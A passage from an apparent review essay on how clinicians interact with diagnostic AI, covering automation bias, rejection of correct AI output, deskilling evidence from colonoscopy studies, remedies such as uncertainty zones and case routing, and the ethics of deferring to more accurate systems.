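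One group of researchers ran the same experiment on several tasks with an AI system that was 73% accurate. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and people with the AI scored 69%, so they must have answered wrongly in at least 4 of every 73 cases the AI got right. On identifying birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If that is right, the least skilled clinicians would gain most from an accurate system but would also be the least able to tell when it is wrong.

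The average should not be applied directly to a hospital, because the participants included doctors, students and paid online workers, and the results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. A particular group of cardiologists could still improve a particular system's output, but this would have to be shown for that group and system.

### Accepting wrong output

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

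The first two columns of figures below are the experiment's results. The last two come from applying the formula above to those results, for software that is right 70% of the time (as in the set of 40) and 90% of the time.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall, software 70% right | Overall, software 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 74% |
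| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 76% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 79% |

The first column shows that all three groups departed from about a fifth of the correct suggestions. This result matters more as software improves, though people usually cite the experiment for the second column, which shows that even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. If software were right 90% of the time, very experienced radiologists performing at these rates would correct about 5 errors in every 100 cases and change about 16 correct outputs to wrong ones.

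These projections are probably too pessimistic. The radiologists had to name the exact category, and two neighbouring categories can lead to the same care. They would also behave differently with a better system. If they trusted it more, they would change fewer correct outputs to wrong ones but also correct fewer errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI, not how they work with a real product. Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, nobody knows how the radiologists would have rated the same images unaided.

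*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a small experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. On scans where the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 7 of 30 readings with the AI and 19 of 30 without it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. This supports the idea that experience protects against false alarms, although 30 readings per group are too few to rule out a modest effect on the experts.

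The unaided comparison matters because a clinician who gives the same wrong answer as the AI might have made that mistake without it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, counts every wrong answer that matches the AI's as automation bias.

AI can also influence clinicians without changing their answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainees reassessed mammograms after seeing the AI output and explained any changes. When they changed the BI-RADS category, they said the AI had shown them something they had overlooked about as often as they said they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI. A trainee who becomes more certain without looking at the image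 again has gained no new evidence and may be less inclined to ask a colleague.

### Rejecting correct output

Clinicians can also make the opposite error and reject correct output, which researchers call algorithmic aversion. It gets less attention than automation bias, but it can do more damage when the system is accurate, because there are many more correct outputs to reject than wrong ones to accept.

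In the EchoNext comparison, the software alone scored 77%, while cardiologists who could see its results scored 69%, according to NewYork-Presbyterian. Even if the cardiologists corrected none of the software's misses, they must have rejected about 10% of its correct findings. If they corrected a quarter of its misses, they rejected about 18%. The developers wrote that this result "warrants further exploration" (quoted in AJMC, 2025). One likely reason cardiologists reject correct findings is that they have no way to check the software when it flags a tracing that looks normal to them.

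Cardiologists also rejected correct output on a task they perform every week. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) tested five American cardiologists on 200 echocardiograms, half of which showed severe narrowing of the aortic valve. Each cardiologist read every echocardiogram twice, at least four weeks apart, with AI help for half of the readings. The AI used only the echocardiogram's measurements, not its images. It flagged all 100 severe cases, 18 of the 50 moderate ones and none of the 50 with mild or no narrowing.

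With the software's help, the cardiologists still missed 16% of the severe cases. The software had flagged every severe case, so the cardiologists' check could only lower the number detected. Their sensitivity rose from 79.4% without the software to 83.8% with it, and their AUROC rose from 0.865 to 0.883, but both changes could be due to chance (p = 0.073 and p = 0.064). Most of the misses involved low-gradient stenosis, in which the valve is severely narrowed but blood flows through it too weakly to produce the usual large pressure difference. Sensitivity for these cases was 66.4% without the software and 71.7% with it.

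Checking could still have been useful in the 18 moderate cases. The cardiologists also got better at deciding whom to refer for further tests (p = 0.016), so some patients may have benefited even when their cardiologist did not accept the software's diagnosis.

The software's perfect score calls for some caution because the definition of severe stenosis relies on the same kinds of measurement that the software uses. This gave it an advantage over a cardiologist who doubted a measurement after looking at the images. Playford and colleagues also report a significant improvement (p = 0.005) after excluding the one cardiologist whose accuracy worsened with AI. Removing the worst result after seeing the data nearly always makes a treatment look better, so the result for all five cardiologists is the one to use. Some of the researchers work for Echo IQ, which makes the software.

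*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (2025) found from hospital records that physicians had changed about 30% of 159,630 automated readings in ordinary work. Those with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7%, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with over 36 years changed 28.4%. The records do not show which changes were correct, so they give the total rate of overriding but not r or w.

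### How radiologists weigh a prediction

An experiment on chest X-rays shows that radiologists can make both errors in the same task. Its first results are several years old, but the latest analysis dates from August 2026. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read X-rays from 324 patients. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and an abnormal outline of the heart or the centre of the chest. The radiologists worked with or without the AI's estimated probability of each finding, and with or without the patient's clinical history. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the reference standard, which was the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

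The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined each radiologist's unaided estimate with the AI's reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates added information that the AI's lacked. Seeing the AI's estimate moved the radiologists' own estimates 18% closer to it, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

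The AI's estimates made little difference on average because gains in some cases offset losses in others. They helped when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, or when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when the AI was uncertain, or when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was there. A person who combined evidence correctly would give an uncertain estimate little weight, and so would not be harmed by it.

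Agarwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to two mistakes. The first is automation neglect, in which clinicians give the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. By itself, this would make the AI less helpful than it could be, but never harmful. The second mistake, which causes the harm, is treating the AI's opinion as independent evidence when it is based on the same image as the clinician's reading.

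Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease, and a shadow on the X-ray is four times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it. Seeing the shadow raises the odds of disease from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. If the AI then flags the same shadow and the radiologist multiplies the odds by four again, they become 16:9, or 64%. The correct figure is still 31%, because the AI has found nothing new. A radiologist who knows that the AI is usually accurate could easily take its agreement as confirmation.

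The finding that radiologists give AI too little weight doesn't contradict the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, because the two measure different things. Anyone who gives a generally accurate system the weight it deserves will sometimes accept its errors. A test built around deliberately wrong suggestions can measure how much those errors hurt radiologists' accuracy, but it can't show that radiologists trust the system too much unless it also counts the cases in which trusting it helped.

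Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied which radiologists benefit most from AI. They used data from 140 of the participants in the same experiment, on 15 findings, so their study does not independently confirm its results. Radiologists' average unaided error ranged from about 6 to 14 points, and the AI's effect ranged from increasing a radiologist's error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4. Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit. Wrong AI predictions made radiologists less accurate on the findings as a whole.

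Weaker radiologists did not reliably benefit more from AI either. A radiologist who scores badly by chance without AI will probably score better next time, with or without help. If researchers use the same cases to measure both unaided skill and improvement, they may mistake this recovery for a benefit of AI. When Yu and colleagues used separate cases for the two measurements, the apparent advantage for weaker radiologists was no longer statistically significant.

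A hospital therefore cannot decide from seniority alone who should use the software. Experience helped readers resist wrong suggestions in the mammography and aneurysm experiments, but it may also lead them to resist correct ones. Playford and colleagues noticed that their more experienced cardiologists seemed less willing to accept the AI's advice, though with five readers this is only an impression.

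### Conditions that encourage each error

AI errors are far more common in these experiments than in ordinary screening. In the main set of mammograms in the 2023 experiment, nearly one in three AI suggestions was wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 people screened, the test cleared 9,449, of whom 6 had the disease. If radiologists checked all the cleared mammograms at 59 seconds each, the average in Grampian, they would read for about 26 hours for each missed cancer. Radiologists may well be less alert after hundreds of correct results, and would then correct a smaller share of errors in practice than in an experiment.

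*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that when software sorts mammograms by risk, radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they recall women from the high-risk list, because it contains more cancers than they are used to.

The evidence that clinicians anchor to the AI's answer when they see it first is weaker than one might expect. In one part of the chest X-ray experiment, 35 radiologists always gave their own assessment before seeing the AI's, and Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the order affected the quality of their readings.

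The effect of time pressure is harder to judge. The cardiologists who read echocardiograms were 24% faster with AI, which could mean that the software saved them work or that they looked less carefully. The chest radiologists were 4% slower with AI, but they had no time limit, so their results are weak evidence of how AI affects reading under time pressure. Physicians in the ECG records changed more of the automated readings outside normal hours, although one might expect tired staff to accept them. But patients who have an ECG at night may be sicker and have tracings that are harder for the software to read.

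Clinicians often use the AI's displayed confidence badly when deciding whether to follow it. A radiologist who is correctly sure that a scan is clear can become doubtful after seeing the AI estimate a 40% chance of disease. Across the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, neither showing the AI's confidence nor showing an explanation significantly changed the combined performance of humans and AI.

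### Remedies that researchers have tested

After the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested three ways to reduce automation bias, according to RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy*: showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making users feel accountable for their decisions. The chest X-ray experiment included versions of all three. The radiologists saw probabilities, studied 50 example cases with the AI's output and had to pass a comprehension test, and some could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy. On average, they still gained nothing from the AI. This makes it unlikely that the three measures together are enough, though the experiment was not designed to test each one separately.

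Warnings that an AI system is unreliable do not seem to be enough to stop clinicians from following its wrong advice either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review for sonographers, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after such a warning. According to the review, no comparable experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong advice during a live scan, so the size of the problem in ultrasound is unknown.

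Asking clinicians to read first did not improve accuracy in the chest X-ray experiment. Reading first may work better if the software shows its result only when it differs from the clinician's. PRAIM's safety net did this for mammograms that a radiologist had cleared, and the alerts that radiologists accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Because these alerts appear only after a radiologist has cleared a mammogram, they cannot lead the radiologist to drop a correct suspicion. However, PRAIM did not compare the safety net with showing the same result from the start.

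A newer approach tells clinicians when to disregard the software. At the December 2026 conference of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Manisha Bahl and colleagues presented a system that sorts its own outputs into three zones. Radiologists can rely on a positive result in one zone and a negative result in another, and in the uncertain zone they are advised to use their own judgment. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports these results:

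| | Unaided | Standard AI | AI with uncertainty zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

The design addresses the problem in the chest X-ray experiment, where uncertain estimates did the most harm. The gain in sensitivity is very large, but it comes from an early study. Specificity, positive predictive value and AUROC did not differ significantly. The article's summary gives the sensitivity as 93% instead of 95%. Unaided radiologists had a negative predictive value of only 66.4%, which implies that roughly half the mammograms showed cancer. In ordinary screening, where almost every woman is healthy, nearly all negative results are already correct, so negative predictive value would improve very little. Bahl said that larger studies were needed in more varied groups of women.

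The remaining remedy is to let the software handle the cases in which it is reliable and have a clinician read the others without seeing its answer, so that clinicians no longer have to combine their judgment with the AI's. Suppose the software is confident about 800 of 1,000 cases and right in 98% of them, but right in only 65% of the other 200. Alone, it gets 914 cases right. If a clinician reviews all 1,000, corrects half the software's errors and changes 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones, the total falls to 911. If the clinician instead reads only the 200 uncertain cases and is right in 80% of them, the total is 944.

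Routing works in this example because the clinician never handles the outputs that are almost always correct. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish handover, in which a person takes over when a system reaches the limits of its competence, from synergy, in which the person also knows when to trust the system and the two together outperform either alone. They regard synergy as the more demanding goal. Routing is easier for people because it needs only handover, provided the software can detect when a case is beyond its competence. If it is confidently wrong about an unusual patient, no clinician will see the case.

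Agarwal and colleagues used their experimental data to calculate the best way to divide chest X-rays between radiologists and AI, taking into account the cost of radiologists' time. Most cases went to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few went to a radiologist with AI help. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI help. No hospital has yet tested this system on patients. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that had divided a task between people and AI in advance. The average result across the three was positive, but the confidence interval ran from a moderate loss to a large gain (g = 0.22, 95% CI −0.42 to 0.87).

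MASAI is the closest large trial to a test of dividing the work between software and clinicians. It used software to set how many radiologists read each mammogram, which reduced their work without lowering detection. But the radiologists also saw the software's score and marks, and a person still read every mammogram, so the trial tested only part of the idea. Of the remedies tried so far, dividing the work has the best support, and the uncertainty zones have the most striking single result. Showing probabilities and explanations, as many products already do, has the weakest record.

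## Evidence that clinicians lose skill when AI does the reading

Clinicians can reliably correct the software's errors only if they can read the test without it. Suppose a clinician corrects 50 of the software's errors but changes 36 correct outputs to wrong ones, a net gain of 14 correct answers. If the clinician's reading skills decline so that they correct only 30 errors but still change 36 correct outputs, their review causes a net loss of 6 correct answers. A review that helps patients today could therefore stop helping them in a few years if working with AI weakens clinicians' reading skills.

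### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

In a Lancet article excerpted in HIFA's *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance* (2025), Tyler Berzin and Eric Topol distinguish three problems. Deskilling is the loss of a skill a clinician already had. Never-skilling is a trainee's failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. Mis-skilling is learning the AI's mistakes. For example, Queen of Hearts missed 15 of 35 heart attacks in patients with left bundle branch block, so a young doctor who learned from its output might come to miss such heart attacks too.

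Researchers can detect deskilling only by testing the same clinicians unaided before and after they work with AI, and never-skilling only by comparing people who trained with AI to people who trained without it. Mis-skilling would show up as clinicians repeating the software's particular errors when they read alone. As evidence of mis-skilling, *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites clinicians who gave up a correct judgment after wrong AI advice, but this shows only that the advice misled them at the time, not that they formed a lasting habit. The paper also notes that an experienced doctor can be a beginner with an unusual presentation, so never-skilling is not limited to trainees.

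### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In November and December 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the live colonoscopy video, as part of a trial called ACCEPT. From then on, the software turned on and off automatically according to the date, so endoscopists kept doing some colonoscopies without it.

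The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, while endoscopists were getting used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

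Clinicians found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations done before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of the 648 unaided examinations done afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5, p = 0.0089). The rate fell at every centre.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, on days without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) |
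| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) |

A commentary in the same journal, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues write more cautiously that exposure to AI "might" reduce detection. Their caution is justified because several other things changed at about the same time.

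The first possible explanation for the fall is a change in the patients. Those in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men. Adjusting for age group, sex and the reason for the examination hardly changed the odds ratio (from 0.70 to 0.69), so these differences do not explain the fall. But the reason for the examination was missing for 37% of patients. Poland had suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. These people may have differed from the earlier patients in ways that were not recorded.

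The suspension also changed the endoscopists' work. The centres did 1,382 eligible colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier endoscopists might withdraw the camera faster and miss more. But the total workload may not have risen, because the screening examinations had stopped. The researchers had no data on withdrawal times, which would help to show whether the endoscopists were rushing.

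Endoscopists probably did not choose easier patients for the days without AI, because the date determined whether AI was used. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study's report does not make clear whether every patient in the second group was randomised. Even perfect randomisation would make the AI and non-AI days of the second period comparable only with each other, not with the period before.

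The small number of endoscopists is a more serious weakness. Detection fell by only 2.9 percentage points among the 14 men, which could be due to chance, but from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women. There is no obvious reason why women would lose the skill faster, so the difference probably comes from a few individuals or the centres where they worked. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the large falls at the best centres may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why detection fell furthest at Centre 3, but it explains the overall fall less well, because the researchers did not choose the centres for high early results.

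The results of the examinations with AI are the hardest to explain by deskilling. In the second period, endoscopists using AI found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% without AI a few months earlier. Randomised trials suggest that such software adds about 8 percentage points, so the rate should have been about 36% if nothing else had changed. Perhaps the endoscopists became less attentive even with the software running. A simpler explanation is that fewer of the later patients had adenomas, which would lower the rates both with and without AI, even if the endoscopists had lost no skill. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% is itself uncertain, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

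Budzyń and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI weakened the unaided control groups in earlier trials and so exaggerated the software's benefit. This is possible, but as Zhou says, one would have to check whether the control-group endoscopists in each trial had been using AI. The Polish study measured adenomas, not cancers, and the highest rate was in the period before AI. It therefore does not show that AI "still spots more cancers overall", which is how an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre interpreted it.

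### Lost skill or lower effort

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues use the short period to argue that the endoscopists' skills would not have drifted for other reasons, but it counts equally against deskilling. They suggest the decline happens because people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a loss of effort rather than ability, and effort might return within days.

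In a letter responding to the study under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that when software reliably detects polyps, endoscopists may watch the screen less closely and spend more effort exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. This division of work is sensible because the software cannot mark a polyp that the camera never shows. But if endoscopists had redirected their effort this way, one would expect good results on the days they used AI, and the 25.3% does not suggest such results.

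In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less across the image when the AI was on. They fear that trainees will learn to look for the software's marks instead of polyps. They also point out that the Polish study did not count sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are easy to miss and can become cancer.

In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the effect could be larger for these lesions. They call their study hypothesis-generating and say the field needs trials to determine whether the effect is real. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not fall (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the study does not show whether patients were harmed.

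### Studies from Japan and Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre for three years. The centre installed AI in half its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers matched 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to 2,356 without it, and plotted a running total of each group's results to see whether detection was improving or declining. In the rooms without AI, endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI arrived kept improving, while those below that rate neither improved nor declined.

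An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, overstates the findings when it calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill endoscopists. Doctors may improve over three years for many reasons. Because the study had no comparison group who never used AI, that improvement could hide a loss caused by AI. The editorial notes that some of the researchers helped develop the software. It also says that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, although everyone in that study was highly experienced.

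A 2026 letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, reports that endoscopists in the Japanese data found significantly more large adenomas, and more than twice as many invasive cancers, in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. It would be surprising if AI made doctors miss half of all invasive cancers, so sicker patients may instead have gone to the rooms without AI despite the matching. Either way, the adenoma detection rate has a weakness as a measure of skill, because an endoscopist can raise it by finding tiny growths while missing dangerous ones.

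Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a trial at three Norwegian clinics that was better designed to detect a lasting loss of skill. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total, each working first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

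| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced group while they used it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. For the experienced group, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall of about five points (odds ratio 0.93, 95% CI 0.76 to 1.12), so a large lasting loss is unlikely but a moderate one is possible.

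The results of the Polish and Norwegian studies, both of which Yuichi Mori worked on, may be compatible. The Polish endoscopists alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once endoscopists stop using the software. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, so it would miss a decline limited to detecting the smallest adenomas.

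Neither study measured how well doctors find growths that the software misses while it is running, which is the skill that supervision needs most. A doctor could maintain a good overall detection rate when working alone, yet stop searching the unmarked parts of the screen when AI is on. To measure this, researchers would need an independent examination of the same patients to identify the growths the software had missed.

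### Trainees

Trainees normally learn by taking on harder cases under supervision. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (2025) warns that software that keeps supplying the answer could deprive them of this practice. The few measurements so far are more encouraging.

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI with three who had trained without it. All six then worked unaided, and the study examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies by each. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others, and found more sessile lesions (12.5% against 7.1%).

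The study's confidence intervals are narrow because it included 6,000 patients, but its evidence about training comes from only six endoscopists, three of whom trained with AI. Even if all three had outperformed the other three, that result would occur by chance one time in 20. The trainees were also not randomised, so the AI group may have included more careful doctors. The study gives a reason to doubt that AI always harms trainees, but it doesn't prove that AI helps them.

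The less experienced Norwegians also showed no loss, but they had gained about 17 months of experience by the final phase and might have been expected to improve. The trial had no group that trained without AI, so it could not show whether they would have improved more without it. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomised study of 12 residents who were learning to classify breast ultrasound images. After training, those who had learned with a computer-aided system scored an average of 52 points, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The software in this study was a teaching aid, and software that gives the answer during a busy shift may have the opposite effect. A researcher quoted by JMIR makes the same distinction between AI that replaces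 mental effort and AI that requires it.

### Mammography and ECGs

There is less evidence of skill loss in the tests at the centre of the debate about AI outperforming clinicians. Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2020 mammography experiment in which detection fell when readers expected computer support. This change in behaviour does not show that the readers had lost skill. In *From resistance to reliance*, a 2026 study of trust in AI, radiologists mostly described deskilling as a worry about the future, not something they had experienced.

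No published cardiology study seems to have measured deskilling directly by testing the same doctors' unaided ECG reading before and after they began to work with AI. Berzin and Topol write that evidence of skill attrition exists for automated ECG interpretation, but a finding that doctors accept a wrong printed reading would not show that they read worse without one. Clinicians interviewed for *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* feared that juniors who grow up with AI would stop practising interpretation, but interviews cannot show whether that fear is correct. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* also finds no direct evidence of deskilling in sonographers.

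Loss of skill may now be hard to measure in ordinary ECG reading, because machines have printed an interpretation for decades and many doctors learned with it. The concern hardly applies to EchoNext, because cardiologists never had the skill that the software supplies.

### Whether clinicians must keep the skill

The argument for keeping the skill is that the software can be wrong, unavailable or unsuited to the patient. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that meaningful human control requires people who can recognise when automation is misleading and respond. A hospital still has to read ECGs when its network fails, and Mia could not read about 10% of the mammograms in Grampian. If clinicians lost the skill, nobody would be able to read these patients' tests.

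This position assumes that the clinician will catch the machine's errors. That is certainly true during a breakdown, when there is no other reader. It is less certain during routine supervision, since the experiments on automation bias show that even very experienced readers accept many wrong outputs. Clinicians who keep their skill can catch errors but may not do so. If they practise every week but accept every output, their skill protects patients only during a breakdown.

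The opposing view is that clinicians can acceptably lose a skill once a machine performs it better, as people gave up much of their mental arithmetic. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how calculators in schools led to fears for children's mathematics. Those fears proved unfounded because schools preserved the core skills and put more emphasis on higher-order reasoning. Clinicians could similarly use the time they now spend on reading to examine patients and plan treatment. Requiring them to keep practising the old skill would also take time from other patients.

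This view assumes that something other than the individual reader will catch the errors, such as a second system, a hospital audit or the manufacturer's monitoring. The comparison with a calculator is weak because a calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, and anyone can check it in seconds. Google's mammography system missed three-quarters of interval cancers in the NHS study, and the women found out months or years later. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre adds that a biased system could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervised it. Van de Sande and colleagues' other comparison, with an autopilot, supports keeping the skill, because Budzyń and colleagues cite research in which heavy automation had weakened pilots' manual flying.

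The case for keeping the skill is stronger at present, because most services have no other reliable way to find the software's errors in time to help the patient. But not every clinician needs to keep every skill. An emergency doctor needs to be able to read an ECG without help, because a patient with a blocked artery cannot wait for the software to be repaired. A screening service can postpone mammograms for a day, so it could manage with a smaller group of expert readers for the cases the software cannot handle. For a task like EchoNext's, the skill worth keeping is recognising from a patient's symptoms and history when to order an echocardiogram.

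### Practice and testing

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend the same for trainees, along with structured tests of competence and teaching on the growths that are easiest to miss. No published trial appears to have tested whether such sessions preserve skill.

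In the Polish study, endoscopists had AI switched off for 47% of their eligible examinations after the software arrived, far more unaided practice than most hospitals would schedule. If their detection really fell because of AI, switching the software off now and then is not enough to preserve skill. The Japanese endoscopists also worked in rooms with and without AI, and their performance did not decline. Unaided sessions may work better if doctors learn afterwards what they missed, but this too needs testing.

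Unaided practice can also harm patients. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists found polyps in more patients when they used AI. Switching it off so that a trainee can practise could leave some patients with undetected polyps that the software would have marked. Mammograms and many non-urgent ECGs allow a safer arrangement, in which the clinician records a reading and then sees the AI result before anyone acts. This gives the clinician practice and immediate feedback while the patient still benefits from the software.

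An audit can show whether a service's unaided detection rate is falling, but it is less reliable for judging one doctor. Zhou describes a programme at Stanford that monitors each endoscopist's detection rates and withdrawal times and takes steps to help those with low rates. But such a programme would need about 820 unaided examinations by the same doctor before the change, and another 820 after it, to have an 80% chance of confirming a fall in detection from 28.4% to 22.4%, so hospitals would have to pool results from several doctors or wait years.

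Test sets of stored cases are quicker because they can contain far more cancers than a radiologist would see in ordinary screening. They can also concentrate on cases where the software is known to fail, such as ECGs with left bundle branch block. But people concentrate harder when they know they are being tested, so a doctor who no longer looks carefully for cancers in routine work could still find them in a test. If the Polish decline was a loss of effort, a test set might not have detected it.

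Trainees need cases set aside for them to read and explain before they see any AI output. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports a recommendation that ultrasound courses preserve unaided scanning while teaching how AI works. Results from Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that trainees do not have to avoid AI altogether. A reasonable course would include both unaided and AI-assisted practice, and would test trainees without the software before allowing them to supervise it.

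### Who is responsible for keeping the skill

The GMC requires doctors to keep their skills up to date, so they cannot leave this wholly to their employers. They can take part in sessions without AI, review their own results and say when they no longer feel able to read a test alone. But doctors will find it difficult to notice their own loss of skill, because they usually never learn about the polyps they miss.

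Van de Sande and colleagues rightly place most of the responsibility on institutions. The hospital decides when the software runs, holds the audit data and sets the number of patients on each list. In Poland, the endoscopists did not control whether the AI was on. A radiologist whose employer schedules AI-assisted reading all day can maintain unaided skill only in their own time. The employer also gains most directly from the saved work. In MASAI, AI reduced the number of readings by 44%, and a service with a similar saving could set aside a small part of the saved time for practice and testing. If it uses all of that time to read more mammograms, it should not expect its radiologists to remain a dependable check on the software.

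## Ethical arguments on whether a clinician should defer to a more accurate system

Even a radiologist who has kept up her skills will sometimes disagree with software that is more accurate than she is. Some ethicists argue that she should then adopt the software's answer in place of her own, which is known as deference. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Clinicians must act on the best available information about the patient.
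2. The AI system's judgment is more accurate than the clinician's.
3. Therefore, the clinician must adopt the system's judgment.

Few people deny that a system's greater accuracy gives clinicians a reason to follow it. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) argue that it would at least be unethical for clinicians to prefer a source they know to be less accurate. In *Physicians’ Professional Role in Clinical Care*, Pozzi and van den Hoven (2023) hold that doctors have a prima facie moral reason to follow AI recommendations, meaning one that counts unless outweighed, and that only solid independent grounds can justify departing from them.

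Bjerring and Busch (2021), whom Pozzi and colleagues quote, write that a practitioner who honours her duty to believe what the evidence supports will align her verdict with that of a superior AI system. They also think this deference is harmful because it will violate central principles of patient-centred medicine.

Grote and Berens (2020) imagine a dermatologist who classifies a skin lesion one way while an algorithm, with similar confidence, classifies it another way. Deferring to the algorithm seems reasonable to them because it has probably learned from several experts, and the dermatologist is only one. But she can't see how the algorithm reached its answer, so she doesn't know how much weight to give it. They also see a risk of paternalism, because a doctor who doesn't know the reasons for a diagnosis can't discuss them with the patient.

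The case for deference is stronger for some newer systems than for the one Grote and Berens imagine. An algorithm that learns from experts' opinions tends to repeat their mistakes. Queen of Hearts learned from angiograms instead, so it can detect signs that experts overlook.

### Where the argument can fail

"Best available information" can mean the most accurate single source or everything the clinician knows, including the AI output. The first premise is plausible only in the second sense, because a doctor shouldn't ignore a patient's symptoms just because a blood test is more accurate.

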